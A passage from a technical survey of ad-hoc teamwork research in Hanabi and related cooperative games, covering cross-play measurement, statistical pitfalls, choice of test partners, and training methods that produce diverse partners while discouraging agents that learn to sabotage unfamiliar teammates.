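Under Premise 3, the builder must commit to one policy, but that policy can adapt to its partner. For example, it can watch the first few hints and then follow whichever convention fits them. Two Hanabi partners are incompatible only if no single policy, even an adaptive one, succeeds with both. This is a much stronger condition than a low cross-play score.

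Research on ad-hoc teamplay has never required an agent's policy to be fixed. Mirsky and colleagues allow it to be static or adaptable, and Stone and colleagues wrote that a successful agent must be prepared to adjust its behaviour to many types of teammates.

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, work out what such an agent has to know. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and a minimum coverage set is one from which nothing can be removed without leaving some partner uncovered. An agent that could identify its partner and imitate the right member of the set would do as well as possible with everybody. In the lever game the minimum coverage set has ten members, because each lever is the only best response to a partner that always pulls it. Mastering all ten is useless in a single round,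 where the agent must choose before it has any evidence. (A second round would change this, because the partner's first choice is then visible.)

An agent has many turns in a Hanabi game to learn how its partner plays, but doing so can lower the score. Sriraman and colleagues note that a policy trained for a whole pool of partners may score less with a given partner than a specialist would, because it has to work out whom it is playing with. If the specialist would score 23 and the requirement is 20, the adapting agent can lose up to three points this way and still meet the requirement. An early misunderstanding that loses all three lives ends the game before the agent can use what it has learned.

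Some good players give a new partner no chance to adapt. For example, a Hanabi agent could expect its partner's first four hints to follow a secret pattern of colour and rank hints, and deliberately lose the game at the first deviation. Its copies know the pattern and can otherwise play almost normally, so its self-play score could stay high. There are $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns, each giving a different version of the agent. If the agent's own play doesn't reveal its pattern, a new partner will on average match the pattern of at most one of the 16 versions, however fast it learns.

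An agent cannot hope to succeed with every good self-play policy in Hanabi. Self-sabotaging partners are enough to show this, without appealing to ordinary conventions. Rahman and colleagues describe real training methods that produce such partners. Cui, Lupu and colleagues call adapting to them a "non-goal", and few builders would disagree. A partner that cooperates in good faith but follows an arbitrary code is a harder case.

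### Partners nobody can redesign

Step 6 is to choose other partners, but a builder often cannot do that. Stone and colleagues expected useful agents to stay in use after nobody could change them any longer. They compared this to the worry over the year 2000 bug, when firms called COBOL programmers out of retirement to repair systems that had become black boxes to their users. In one of their worked examples, a capable agent is paired with a teammate that knows less. They admit that improving the teammate is tempting, but rule it out because the teammate "is what it is".

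One of the three assumptions that define the field, according to Mirsky and colleagues, is that the agent may influence what its teammates do during the task but cannot change their policies. Removing the awkward partners therefore changes the problem. If the partner is an old machine that always pulls the fourth lever, the agent should pull that lever too. An agent that keeps pulling the one lever that differs from the rest will never earn a reward with this partner.

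The strength of this reply depends on why the self-play agents are in the pool. If they are products already in use, leaving them out removes partners that a new agent must be able to work with. But in most Hanabi research, experimenters train them only as stand-ins for unknown future partners. Their private codes may be accidents of the training method that those partners will not share, in which case Cui and colleagues have good reason to leave them out.

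People are good-faith partners, but their conventions can be arbitrary. Sriraman and colleagues argue that people do not always settle on the solution that stands out, even when there is one, and that personal context and earlier interactions shape their choice. They do not measure this, but the Hanabi players who publish and teach their conventions fit the description. A test that admits only policies derivable without prior agreement could exclude those players along with the self-play agents.

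Hammond, Craggs and colleagues returned to this requirement in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), using ordinary self-play agents as Hanabi partners. Varying the colour conventions that their agent met in training raised its scores with unseen partners from the same population by up to 17%. Jakob Foerster co-wrote this paper, the Other-Play paper, Treutlein and colleagues' analysis and the K-level paper, so the criticism and one of the attempts to overcome it come from overlapping groups of researchers. The gain shows that better training helps with such partners, but not that it brings success with every partner, since an average can rise while some pairings still do very badly.

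Restricting the pool to well-behaved partners does not guarantee success with all of them either. Cui, Lupu and colleagues expect a reasonable partner to avoid sabotage and arbitrary conventions, and its scores to decline gradually as its partners become less familiar. They trained agents to meet these conditions while differing as much as possible from existing ones. Every agent in their comparison averaged more than 20 points with copies of itself, but several pairs of different agents averaged less than 5. This shows that two strong Hanabi players can fail together without either relying on sabotage. It does not show how common such failures are, because the researchers built the new agents to clash with particular partners.

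## Measuring how far good Hanabi agents fit together

Before designing an ad-hoc player, a builder can measure the overlap that Cui and colleagues left unmeasured, at least for a given training method, by training several agents separately and having them play together. Hanabi agents with almost identical self-play scores have averaged anywhere from 2.5 to more than 24 points with each other, depending on the training method.

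### Running the check

1. Train several agents separately with the same method. Change the random seed each time, and preferably also the network and other details that another team might choose differently.
2. Discard the agents that play badly with copies of themselves.
3. Play every pair in both seatings, for at least 1,000 games each.
4. Compare the mean self-play score with the mean cross-play score, and look at the whole matrix.
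5. Tabulate how each agent responds to each hint when it plays with its copy.

The second step matters because training often fails. When Bard and colleagues ran one method 50 times on the two-player game, about a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points. An agent that weak would do badly with any partner, so its cross-play scores are not evidence about conventions. The builder should set the threshold before pairing any of the agents and apply it only to self-play scores. Discarding agents because they fail with the others would remove the incompatibility the check is meant to detect.

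Training takes almost all of the computing time. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) report in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that training one two-player agent took more than 40 hours on a single graphics card, while 5,000 test games took about a quarter of a second. At those speeds, training twelve agents on one card would take at least 20 days, and filling their full matrix of 144 cells with 5,000 games each would take about 36 seconds. Researchers therefore have no reason to limit the number of test games, but there is a strong temptation to train fewer agents.

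### The same game with different training methods

Bard and colleagues took the ten best of their 50 runs and added one agent trained by a different method, Rainbow. The ten came from an actor-critic method, in which a network learns both to choose moves and to predict the final score. Each pair played 1,000 games, with the starting player chosen at random. Every agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Scores dropped sharply with other agents, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner except their own copies. Results were similar in the four-player game, in which one agent joined three copies of another.

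The matrix contains only one Rainbow agent because separate Rainbow runs had learned nearly the same strategy. They mostly hinted ranks, usually to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, and no colour had a special meaning. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons. A Rainbow agent remembers only the last action, which limits the strategies it can learn. It also explores so randomly at first that it loses every game, so all runs may begin to improve from much the same point. Bard and colleagues judged the similarity from the agents' behaviour and did not report cross-play between Rainbow runs. Still, a matrix of eleven Rainbow agents playing the same game would probably have shown them working together far better than the agents in the published matrix.

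Hu and colleagues compared four methods that build on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi self-play. Two of them add an auxiliary task, in which the network also predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown, and two add Other-Play, which trains agents to cope with partners who have relabelled the colours. For each method they trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and every pair played 10,000 games.

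| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play, all 12 agents | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, so they don't predict the differences in cross-play. The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores by 15 points, although it was designed to improve play in Hanabi, not to make separately trained agents compatible. Hu and colleagues think that it pushes all agents towards acting on grounded information.

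The last two columns also reveal how the worst agent did. Twelve agents make 132 off-diagonal cells, and 22 of them involve any given agent. For SAD with Other-Play, the worst agent's average with the other eleven was therefore

$$\frac{132 \times 15.32 - 110 \times 18.28}{22} \approx 0.5.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.5 for SAD with the auxiliary task, and about 20 for SAD with both. So the means of 15.32 and 17.65 each come from eleven agents that mostly cooperate and one that fails with everybody, rather than from agents that all cooperate moderately well. By contrast, removing the worst agent from plain SAD hardly helps.

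Network design also affected compatibility. With Other-Play, the three agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly, and cross-play scores fell as the designs became more complicated. The Rainbow runs also suggest that simpler networks lead to more compatible agents, but Forkel and colleagues found that this isn't always true. To become compatible, their agents without memory needed a much stronger push towards randomness during training than agents that could remember earlier turns. The researchers suggest that an agent that sees only the latest observation struggles to work out what its partner means, and so has to rely on very specialised conventions.

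That push is set by a single number in the training settings, and it can matter more than everything else. In otherwise ordinary self-play training, raising the number from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the mean cross-play score of Forkel and colleagues' agents from 15.45 to 24.45, while their self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48.

These results weaken the claim that good self-play policies in Hanabi have little overlap with policies suited to coordination. The claim fits plain SAD and Bard and colleagues' actor-critic agents well, but it is wrong about the policies that self-play finds under Forkel and colleagues' settings, nearly all of which work together. The incompatible policies still exist, so the task is no easier for an agent that must play well with *any* good self-play policy. But how much overlap a builder encounters depends on the partners' training method, network and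 settings as well as on the game.

### Reading the hints

A matrix shows which agents fail together but not why. For the fifth step, Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games per agent and counted how often each action followed each other action. If $N(a)$ is the number of times action $a$ occurs and $N(a, a')$ the number of times $a'$ comes straight after it, the table contains

$$P(a' \mid a) = \frac{N(a, a')}{N(a)}.$$

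Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions: five discards and five plays, one of each per card position, plus five colour hints and five rank hints. The rows for the ten hints show roughly what each hint means.

Bard and colleagues' tables show how strong such a habit can be. The actor-critic agent that treats colour hints as a signal to discard its fourth card does this after about 40% of hints of each colour, though that discard makes up only about 10% of its moves overall. Two separately trained Rainbow agents both play their newest card about half the time after a hint of rank 1, 2 or 3. A builder who compares these tables can predict that the actor-critic agent will have trouble with any partner that uses colour hints to get cards played.

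Hu and colleagues used the tables to compare their best agents with those agents' worst partners. The best agent trained with SAD and Other-Play tends to give a colour hint to mean "save this card", or to narrow a card down before adding a rank hint. Its worst partner takes every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play does not rule this out, because the hint means the same thing for all five colours, so relabelling them changes nothing. This partner is probably the one that averaged half a point with the others.

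The tables can also show a problem that isn't apparent from a good cross-play score. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four agents, with the agents in each group learning together. Agents from different groups averaged about 20 points, against about 23.5 within a group. The two groups read colour hints in conflicting ways, and they did well together only because they seldom gave any. They could have lost games with a partner who gave colour hints often.

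The tables can show a clash between two agents, but matching tables don't rule one out, because the counts average over every situation in which a hint occurs. Two agents could play their newest card equally often after a "green" hint but do so in different situations.

### Seeds as a substitute for separate teams

A matrix that varies only the random seed overstates how well agents fit together if agents from different teams would clash more than agents from different seeds. Wolski and colleagues found almost no such difference for Other-Play in Yokai, which is somewhat reassuring. They trained eight policies for each of 22 implementations, 176 in all. The implementations differed in the type and depth of the network, how its weights were initialized, how the learning rate changed over time, how much future rewards counted, and several other details that programmers often settle without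 much thought.

The two nearly equal averages have 95% confidence intervals of 4.61 to 5.17 points within an implementation and 4.75 to 4.94 across implementations. A gap of about 0.3 points is still possible, but not one as large as the collapse that Bard and colleagues saw.

The self-play threshold removed half of the implementations, including all the networks without memory, so the comparison covers only two similar kinds of recurrent network. This limits what the comparison shows about Hanabi, especially since Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi results suggest that memory is one of the differences that matter most for compatibility. Wolski and colleagues also used only one underlying learning algorithm. Their result is a reason not to worry much about small programming choices when using Other-Play, but it would be rash to assume the same of plain self-play, where agents may settle on different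 conventions whenever anything changes.

### How far Hanabi still separates methods

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores has almost disappeared for agents trained by the best current methods. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) report that in two-player Hanabi it fell from 8.6% for the best Other-Play agents of 2020 to below 0.1% for Forkel and colleagues' agents. The latest version of Forkel and colleagues' table gives scores of 24.48 and 24.45, which puts the gap slightly above 0.1%. Even perfect play would average slightly less than 25, so there is very little left to gain. Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that Hanabi has become less useful for tracking progress, and they offer Yokai as a harder test.

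In the version they recommend, two players sort nine face-down cards into three colour groups. On each turn a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. Hint cards can show several colours and need not be truthful. A player may also end the game early. This earns far more points if the groups are complete but loses points if they are not, so each player has to judge what the other has understood. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained twelve agents per method and let them see the colours of cards they had already looked at, to separate coordination from memory.

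| Training method, in Yokai | Self-play | Cross-play, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
| High-entropy self-play (Forkel and colleagues) | 7.5 | 4.1 ± 0.8 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 ± 0.1 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 ± 0.3 |

The methods that nearly close the gap in Hanabi all fall well short of closing it in Yokai. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also report that the ranking reverses. In Hanabi, the high-entropy method leads and Other-Play comes last of the three, but in Yokai Other-Play leads. Off-Belief Learning clearly falls to last place in Yokai, but the order of the other two is uncertain because they differ by only 0.7 points, less than the standard error of the high-entropy result. With three players, the high-entropy agents learned to end the game at once, which is better evidence that the method does not carry over to Yokai.

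Hanabi no longer separates the best zero-shot coordination methods well when each method's agents are tested only with one another. Forkel and colleagues' agents score 24.45 together, but that does not imply that any of them could play well with a plain SAD agent or with Bard and colleagues' actor-critic agents. Measuring ad-hoc teamplay would require a matrix of scores that pairs agents from different methods, and there is no reason to think Hanabi has become easy by that measure.

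### How many agents are enough

Cross-play scores often fall into clusters, and a few training runs can easily miss one. Suppose a method leads to one of two incompatible conventions with equal probability. Four runs have a one in eight chance of all reaching the same convention, which would make the method look perfectly compatible. If a convention appears in only 10% of runs, four runs miss it 66% of the time, eight miss it 43% of the time and twelve miss it 28% of the time. It takes 22 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 10%. Forkel and colleagues used four runs for most of their Hanabi results, which is understandable since each run took 40 hours, but four runs could easily miss a rare incompatible convention.

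A large matrix can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Twelve agents fill 132 off-diagonal cells, but these are not 132 independent observations, because each agent appears in 22 of them. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual standard error ignores this. It takes the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the off-diagonal cells and divides by the square root of their number:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{usual}} = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{S(S-1)}}.$$

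They propose splitting the agents into separate pairs, so that each agent is used once. With $S$ agents there are $S/2$ pair scores, each averaged over both seatings. If $\hat\sigma_{\text{pairs}}$ is their standard deviation, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{pairs}}}{\sqrt{S/2}}.$$

Suppose, for example, that one training run in twelve, on average, produces a misfit that scores 0 with every other agent, and that all other pairs score 20. A set of twelve runs with one misfit has a cross-play mean of 16.7 and a usual standard error of 0.65. But 35% of sets of twelve runs contain no misfit and have a mean of 20, while 19% contain two and have a mean of 13.6. Across many repetitions, the standard deviation of the mean is about 2.9, more than four times the usual standard error. Splitting the runs into six separate pairs gives a true standard error of about 3.0, so this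 method loses little precision, and its standard error formula allows for misfits.

Hu and colleagues also report a standard error of 0.65 for SAD with Other-Play, whose matrix has much the same shape as the one in the example. That figure is best treated as far too small. Plain SAD still ranks reliably below the other three methods, but the two middle methods, which scored 15.32 and 17.65, could easily swap places in new runs.

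The better formula cannot make up for too few runs. If the twelve runs include no misfit, all six pairs score 20 and the estimated standard error is zero. Forkel and colleagues use the usual formula for their main Hanabi table, partly to save computation and partly to match earlier papers. A reasonable compromise is to take the mean from the full matrix, since that mean is unbiased, take the standard error from separate pairs, and print the matrix so that readers can see the clusters. Wolski and colleagues used separate pairs but still found the full matrix useful, because they could see from it that three of the eight agents in one implementation were noticeably weaker than the rest.

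### Two causes of a low score

Even after weak agents are excluded, some low cross-play scores come from clashing conventions, as when a colour hint means "save" to one agent and "play" to another, while others come from brittle policies. In self-play, an agent sees only the positions that its own habits produce, and nothing in its training corrects what it does in other positions. It may therefore blunder there even when its partner's move has an obvious meaning.

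The clearest case is SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. It works out what its cards could be by assuming that its partner follows the same rules. When that assumption is false, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity. Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with their actor-critic agents, and it crashed in every game because the partner made a move that the program assumed would never happen. Simple repairs stopped the crashes but produced scores of zero. A learned agent always picks some action instead of crashing, so this kind of failure is harder to see.

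Ruhdorfer and colleagues looked for such confusion inside their Yokai agents. They trained a linear classifier on self-play games to predict the colours of the cards from an agent's memory state, then applied it to games with unfamiliar partners, where it was less accurate. This fits the idea that agents lose track of the cards when a partner follows other conventions. However, the agents may have stored the same knowledge in a form that the classifier, trained only on self-play, could not decode.

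They also argue that strong self-play combined with weak cross-play indicates a coordination problem rather than a game that is too hard to learn. That is sound, but agents that blunder in unfamiliar positions would show the same pattern as agents that misread hints. The distinction matters because wider experience in training might fix the blunders, while two agents that interpret "green" in opposite ways would keep misunderstanding each other unless one adapted.

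A builder can partly separate the two causes by replaying the failed games and finding the first lost life. If the loss follows a hint that the two agents' tables translate differently, a clash is the likely cause. If the tables agree but neither agent reaches that position when playing with a copy of itself, unfamiliarity is more likely. Many games will contain both, because the first misread hint leads to a play or discard that neither agent's usual partner would have made, and from then on both agents are playing in positions they have rarely seen.

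## Choosing the partners used in the test

Cui and colleagues left self-play agents out of their ad-hoc experiments, so they built three other partners. One hints mostly by rank, one hints mostly by colour, and one imitates people. The choice of partners matters because a Hanabi agent that averages 24 points with a copy of itself may average 5 with one reasonable partner and 12 with another.

### Rank Bot, Color Bot and Clone Bot

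Rank Bot comes from Other-Play, which relabels the colours but not the ranks during training. Agents trained this way tend to hint the rank of a playable card. For example, if red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn red 3, Rank Bot hints "3", and a partner that follows the same convention plays the card without knowing its colour.

Cui and colleagues wanted a colour-hinting counterpart but found it hard to get one from ordinary training. They gave the agent an extra reward of 0.25 for each colour hint until training converged, then removed the bonus and trained for another 24 hours. Because results could still vary between runs, they also blanked out the part of the agent's input that shows the last move. The agent can work out that move from the board, but seeing it directly makes arbitrary conventions easier to learn.

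Clone Bot learned from 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena. Each game supplied two training examples, one from each seat, and the bot learned to predict the person's move. After each pass through the data, the bot played 1,000 games with itself. Cui and colleagues kept the version with the highest score, which is not necessarily the one that plays most like a person.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues later paired bots of these three kinds with each other and with an Off-Belief Learning agent. The table averages over both seating orders.

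| | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot | Off-Belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 24.1 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Color Bot | 4.7 | 24.3 | 14.0 | 22.6 |
| Clone Bot | 9.4 | 14.0 | 20.8 | 15.7 |
| Off-Belief agent | 12.4 | 22.6 | 15.7 | 24.4 |

### The circularity objection

Cui and colleagues say they chose partners that "can be meaningfully coordinated with". The original requirement was to do well with any good player. If a partner is chosen because agents can coordinate with it, some success is built into the selection, and a good score no longer shows that the agent can do well with any good player.

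The objection would be decisive if Cui and colleagues had tested their agent with many bots and kept only those it played well with. Nothing in their account suggests they did, and their best agent averaged only about 17 points with the three bots, compared with 23 in cross-play. The pool also isn't trivially easy, since Rank Bot and Color Bot average only 4.7 points when paired with each other, so an agent that copied one of them would fail with the other.

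The paper has no rule for deciding which partners an agent can meaningfully coordinate with. If the agent fails with a new bot, its designers can either blame the agent or call the bot an unsuitable partner, and readers cannot tell which is right. This matters in practice because Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can be brittle with unseen bots.

A rule fixed in advance that doesn't mention the tested agent would help. For example, a tester could admit any partner that averages at least 20 points with some agent trained by a different method. In the table, Color Bot and the Off-Belief agent meet this standard, but Rank Bot (at most 12.4) and Clone Bot (at most 15.7), the only partner based on human play, do not. If separate runs of the same method also count, Rank Bot probably qualifies, because Cui and colleagues' Other-Play agents averaged 21.8 with each other. Neither rule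 is obviously right, but readers can apply either one to a new partner and debate the result.

### Hand-written partners

*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) used seven programs with hand-written rules as partners. Most play a card that is certain to be safe, discard one that is certain to be useless, or hint at a playable card. IGGI plays a card only when it is certain to be safe, while Piers and VDB accept a 60% chance of success. Outer keeps track of what its partner has already been told, but Internal does not and may repeat hints.

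Two of the seven programs play very badly. One picks legal moves at random, and the other, Flawed, gives random hints and plays cards with as little as a 25% chance of success. Including them would make the averages misleadingly low, so the table shows only the other five. Canaan and colleagues trained five Rainbow agents in self-play and another with all seven programs. Of the five self-play agents, the table shows the one that did best with these partners.

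| Partner | With its own copy | Best score with any agent in the study | Rainbow, self-play | Rainbow, trained with all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 15.87 | 16.85 | 4.08 | 16.31 |
| Internal | 10.20 | 13.67 | 3.76 | 10.85 |
| Outer | 13.79 | 15.65 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| VDB | 16.06 | 17.23 | 8.94 | 15.70 |
| Piers | 16.92 | 17.23 | 8.83 | 15.80 |
| Mean | 14.57 | 16.13 | 6.53 | 14.47 |

The self-play Rainbow agents cooperate very well with each other. Every pair from different runs averaged between 18.3 and 19.3 points, which confirms what Bard and colleagues had inferred from the agents' behaviour. Good cross-play between runs of one method evidently doesn't carry over to games with simple programs that play mostly by common sense.

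The last column looks much better, but that agent averaged only 5.62 with a copy of itself. Canaan and colleagues suggest this is because a learner isn't punished for misleading hints when it plays with IGGI and Outer, which never act on partial information. It can therefore learn to trust every hint without learning to give reliable ones. Rainbow agents trained with IGGI alone or Outer alone averaged 0.37 with copies of themselves.

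These five partners are also a weak test of adaptation. Piers follows a fixed list of rules, yet it averages 15.85 points with the other four. Testing whether an agent can recognise unfamiliar conventions requires a group of partners that no single fixed policy can play well with.

### Populations bred for variety

In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) replaced the handful of programs with hundreds. They used MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps the best solution found for each type of behaviour, or niche. They measured behaviour in two ways. Communicativeness is how often an agent hints when a token is available. Information per play is the share of a card's two facts, colour and rank, that the agent knows on average when it plays the card. They divided each scale into 20 steps, which gives 400 niches.

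Each agent is a list of 15 rules chosen from 135, and it follows the first rule that applies. The search starts with 10,000 random lists, then alters and combines the best ones so far. A new agent replaces the current holder of a niche if it scores higher in self-play, where an agent plays with copies of itself. Each of three runs had filled 310 or 311 niches after a million candidates. The best agents averaged about 20 points in self-play, but the mean over all filled niches was only 10, so many members of the pool are not good players.

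The agents differed more in their habits than in which partners suited them. From each population, Canaan and colleagues picked a generalist, the member with the best average score across all partners. They compared it with an oracle that was given each partner's niche and used the member best suited to that niche. The generalist averaged 12.25 points and the oracle 12.99, so knowing the niche added only 0.7 points. The oracle could choose only among evolved agents, and a trained best response might have gained more. An adaptive agent that had to estimate the niche during play averaged 10.37. Its estimates were usually wrong, probably because partners behaved differently with it than with copies of themselves.

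Designers can tune their agents to a public test pool, but other researchers cannot repeat a test that uses a secret one. As a compromise, Canaan and colleagues propose publishing the procedure for generating partners and using it to create new ones. Their generalists averaged 11.93 points with the two populations they did not come from, only 0.3 less than with their own. However, agents from the same niche in different runs chose the same move in 62% of positions, so a new population partly repeats the old one.

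### Partners from other learning algorithms

Learning agents can develop conventions that no programmer would think to write. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes intra-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of one method, from inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from different methods. Inter-algorithm cross-play is the broader test, but its result depends on which methods the tester includes.

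They trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods and played all 900 ordered pairings, including each agent with its copy. For each pairing they measured how closely the test partner $p$ resembled the agent's training partner $q$:

$$S = \Pr\big[\,p(\tau) = q(\tau)\,\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a history from games between the agent and $p$. In self-play, $q$ is the agent's own copy, so $S$ is the share of moves on which the stranger does what the agent would have done. The correlation between $S$ and the score was between 0.87 and 0.91. A pool of close relatives will therefore tend to flatter an agent.

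A partner trained with a different algorithm is not necessarily harder to play with. Agents trained with value-decomposition networks, one of the three methods, averaged 7.70 points with each other and 9.97 with agents from the other two methods. Measuring how similar the agents are, or at least printing the cross-play matrix, is a better way to check a pool of partners than counting the algorithms in it.

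### Training partners to be incompatible

A more direct way to get variety is to train a new agent to do well with its copy and badly with an existing agent $\mu$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, \pi) - \lambda\, J(\pi, \mu).$$

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, show why this makes sense. Suppose a builder has a set $D$ of agents and meets each partner with whichever member suits it best. Adding $\pi$ to the set raises the expected score by at least

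$$p(\pi)\,\Big[J(\pi, \pi) - \max_{d \in D} J(\pi, d)\Big],$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the chance of meeting $\pi$ as a partner. Low cross-play scores with the existing set make the gain larger. Simply comparing moves would not work as well, because two cooks who take different routes to the same stove can still work together perfectly.

Because the objective leaves out $p(\pi)$, it can reward sabotage. In the plain version of the method, an agent plays each training game either with a copy of itself, where points count in its favour, or with $\mu$, where they count against it. An agent that can tell the two apart does best by cooperating with its copy and deliberately losing with everyone else. It can recognise strangers with a password, like the secret hint pattern described earlier. Its cross-play scores make it look extremely diverse, but $p(\pi)$ is close to zero because hardly any real partner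 would behave like that.

Cui, Lupu and colleagues trained agents this way against four targets. All the agents averaged nearly 24 points with copies of themselves and almost zero with their targets. To find out why, they counted sabotages, meaning plays of cards that the revealed information had already ruled out. The table compares the plain method with their alternative, ADVERSITY, whose agents also averaged about 24 in self-play.

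| Target | Plain: separate runs together | Plain: sabotages per game | ADVERSITY: score with target | ADVERSITY: separate runs together | ADVERSITY: sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.64 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 1.36 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 6.22 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
| Off-Belief agent | 3.39 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

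The plain agents also committed sabotage about 1.6 times per game when playing with bots they had never trained against. The count for Color Bot is low partly because a colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. The agent trained against Color Bot instead played cards it had no hints about, which is just as destructive but falls outside the definition of sabotage.

### Three ways to prevent sabotage

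ADVERSITY prevents the agent from working out whom it is playing with. At every move, with probability $\lambda$, training replaces the actual deal of cards with an imagined one that fits what the agent has seen, assuming the target made all the earlier moves. The target then makes the next move, and the rewards count negatively. Otherwise, training imagines a deal from a more neutral reading of the same history, a copy of the agent makes the next move, and the rewards count normally. Since the same history can lead to either case, the agent can't use a password to identify its partner. Training repeats this over seven levels while $\lambda$ falls from 0.25 to zero, so the last levels only improve the agent's play.

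The agent trained to differ from Rank Bot is the clearest success. It learned to mark playable cards by colour, and it averaged about 20 points with both Color Bot and the Off-Belief agent, although it had trained with neither. Results for the other targets are mixed. Agents trained in separate runs to differ from Color Bot or the Off-Belief agent often failed when paired with each other, so some of them probably still rely on arbitrary conventions. The method also takes a lot of computation, which makes it hard to produce a large pool of partners.

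ADVERSITY relies on reimagining hidden cards, so it does not work in games where players see everything. For those games, Sarkar and colleagues developed CoMeDi, which adds "mixed play". Moves come from a mixture of self-play and cross-play until a random moment in the game, after which the agent plays with its copy and earns points normally. Ruining the game when the other player fails the password test is therefore risky, because the agent may soon have to earn points from the position it has reached.

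They tested this in a small game in which two players on a line of five places try to land on the same spot. Without mixed play, the second agent deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games and averaged 1.62 out of 2 with its copy. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, it never stepped off and scored the full 2. A weight of 1 was too high, because the second agent then earned a perfect score with the first in 24% of cross-play games, even though the two were supposed to differ.

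Partners that act in good faith also seem better for training. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, 25 people averaged 3.68 with an agent trained on a CoMeDi pool, 2.48 with an agent whose pool lacked mixed play, and 2.08 with an ordinary self-play agent.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that hiding the partner's identity is not enough. In one example, one player chooses A or B while the other chooses C, D or E, and both receive the number shown.

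| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A with C and B with E are two good conventions. Each earns 1 with its copy, and mixed pairs earn 0. If the first convention replaces C with D, it earns 0.9 with its copy, and the two mixed pairs average −0.5. If training subtracts $\lambda$ times the mixed average, it favors this change whenever $0.9 + 0.5\lambda > 1$, that is, whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. D is always worse than C, so the change is sabotage, even though neither player ever sees anything that could identify the other.

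Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every agent to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\exists\, \pi' \ \text{ such that } \ \pi \in BR(\pi').$$

This excludes D. To enforce the condition, Rational Policy Gradient gives each agent a temporary training partner called a manipulator. The agent is trained only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator predicts how the agent will learn from their games and steers it towards policies that work poorly with the rest of the population.

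In Overcooked's smallest kitchen, agents trained by the plain method scored 240 with copies of themselves and 1.25 in cross-play. CoMeDi agents scored 220 and 2. Both kinds of agent stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop unfamiliar partners from finishing a dish. Agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both settings, which suggests that this kitchen offers almost no incompatible ways to play and that the low scores came from sabotage.

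The best-response condition still allows some sabotage in longer games. An agent that ruins the game after a wrong password can be a best response to its own copy, because the copy always gives the right one. Lauffer and colleagues' agents also play some training games with one another for the normal reward, which probably does much to discourage such behaviour. The method has not yet produced partners for full Hanabi. The experiments used versions with three or four colours and agents without memory, and training took about three times as long as with the plain method.

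### A shared test set

The *JaxAHT* library offers ready-made partners for Hanabi, Overcooked and a foraging game, so that researchers can compare results without each building their own pool of partners. Its Hanabi partners include SmartBot, the hand-written agents that Canaan and colleagues used, and agents trained by several methods, including CoMeDi. For human-like partners, the library refers users to Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark.

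The library divides an agent's score with partner $p$ by the score of a best response to $p$. A score of 10 is therefore good if the best response scores 11, but poor if it scores 24. Nobody can calculate an exact best response in full Hanabi, so the library trains a response to each partner, tests every response with every partner, and uses the highest score found for each partner.

This search matters because an agent trained with only one partner often doesn't reach the best possible score with that partner. In games with IGGI, Canaan and colleagues' Rainbow agent trained only with IGGI averaged 11.01, while the one trained with all seven programs averaged 16.31. Using 11.01 as the best possible score would make any agent that scored 11 look nearly perfect.

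Partners in a public test set may be related to those used in training. *JaxAHT* uses some of the same methods to generate both, so a builder who trains with a CoMeDi pool will face related agents in the test. Given the correlation Yu and colleagues found, the builder should report results with those partners separately.

### Running and reporting the test

1. Name the partners the agent is likely to meet, and write down the rule for admitting test partners before trying the agent with any of them. If old self-play programs will be in use, include them.
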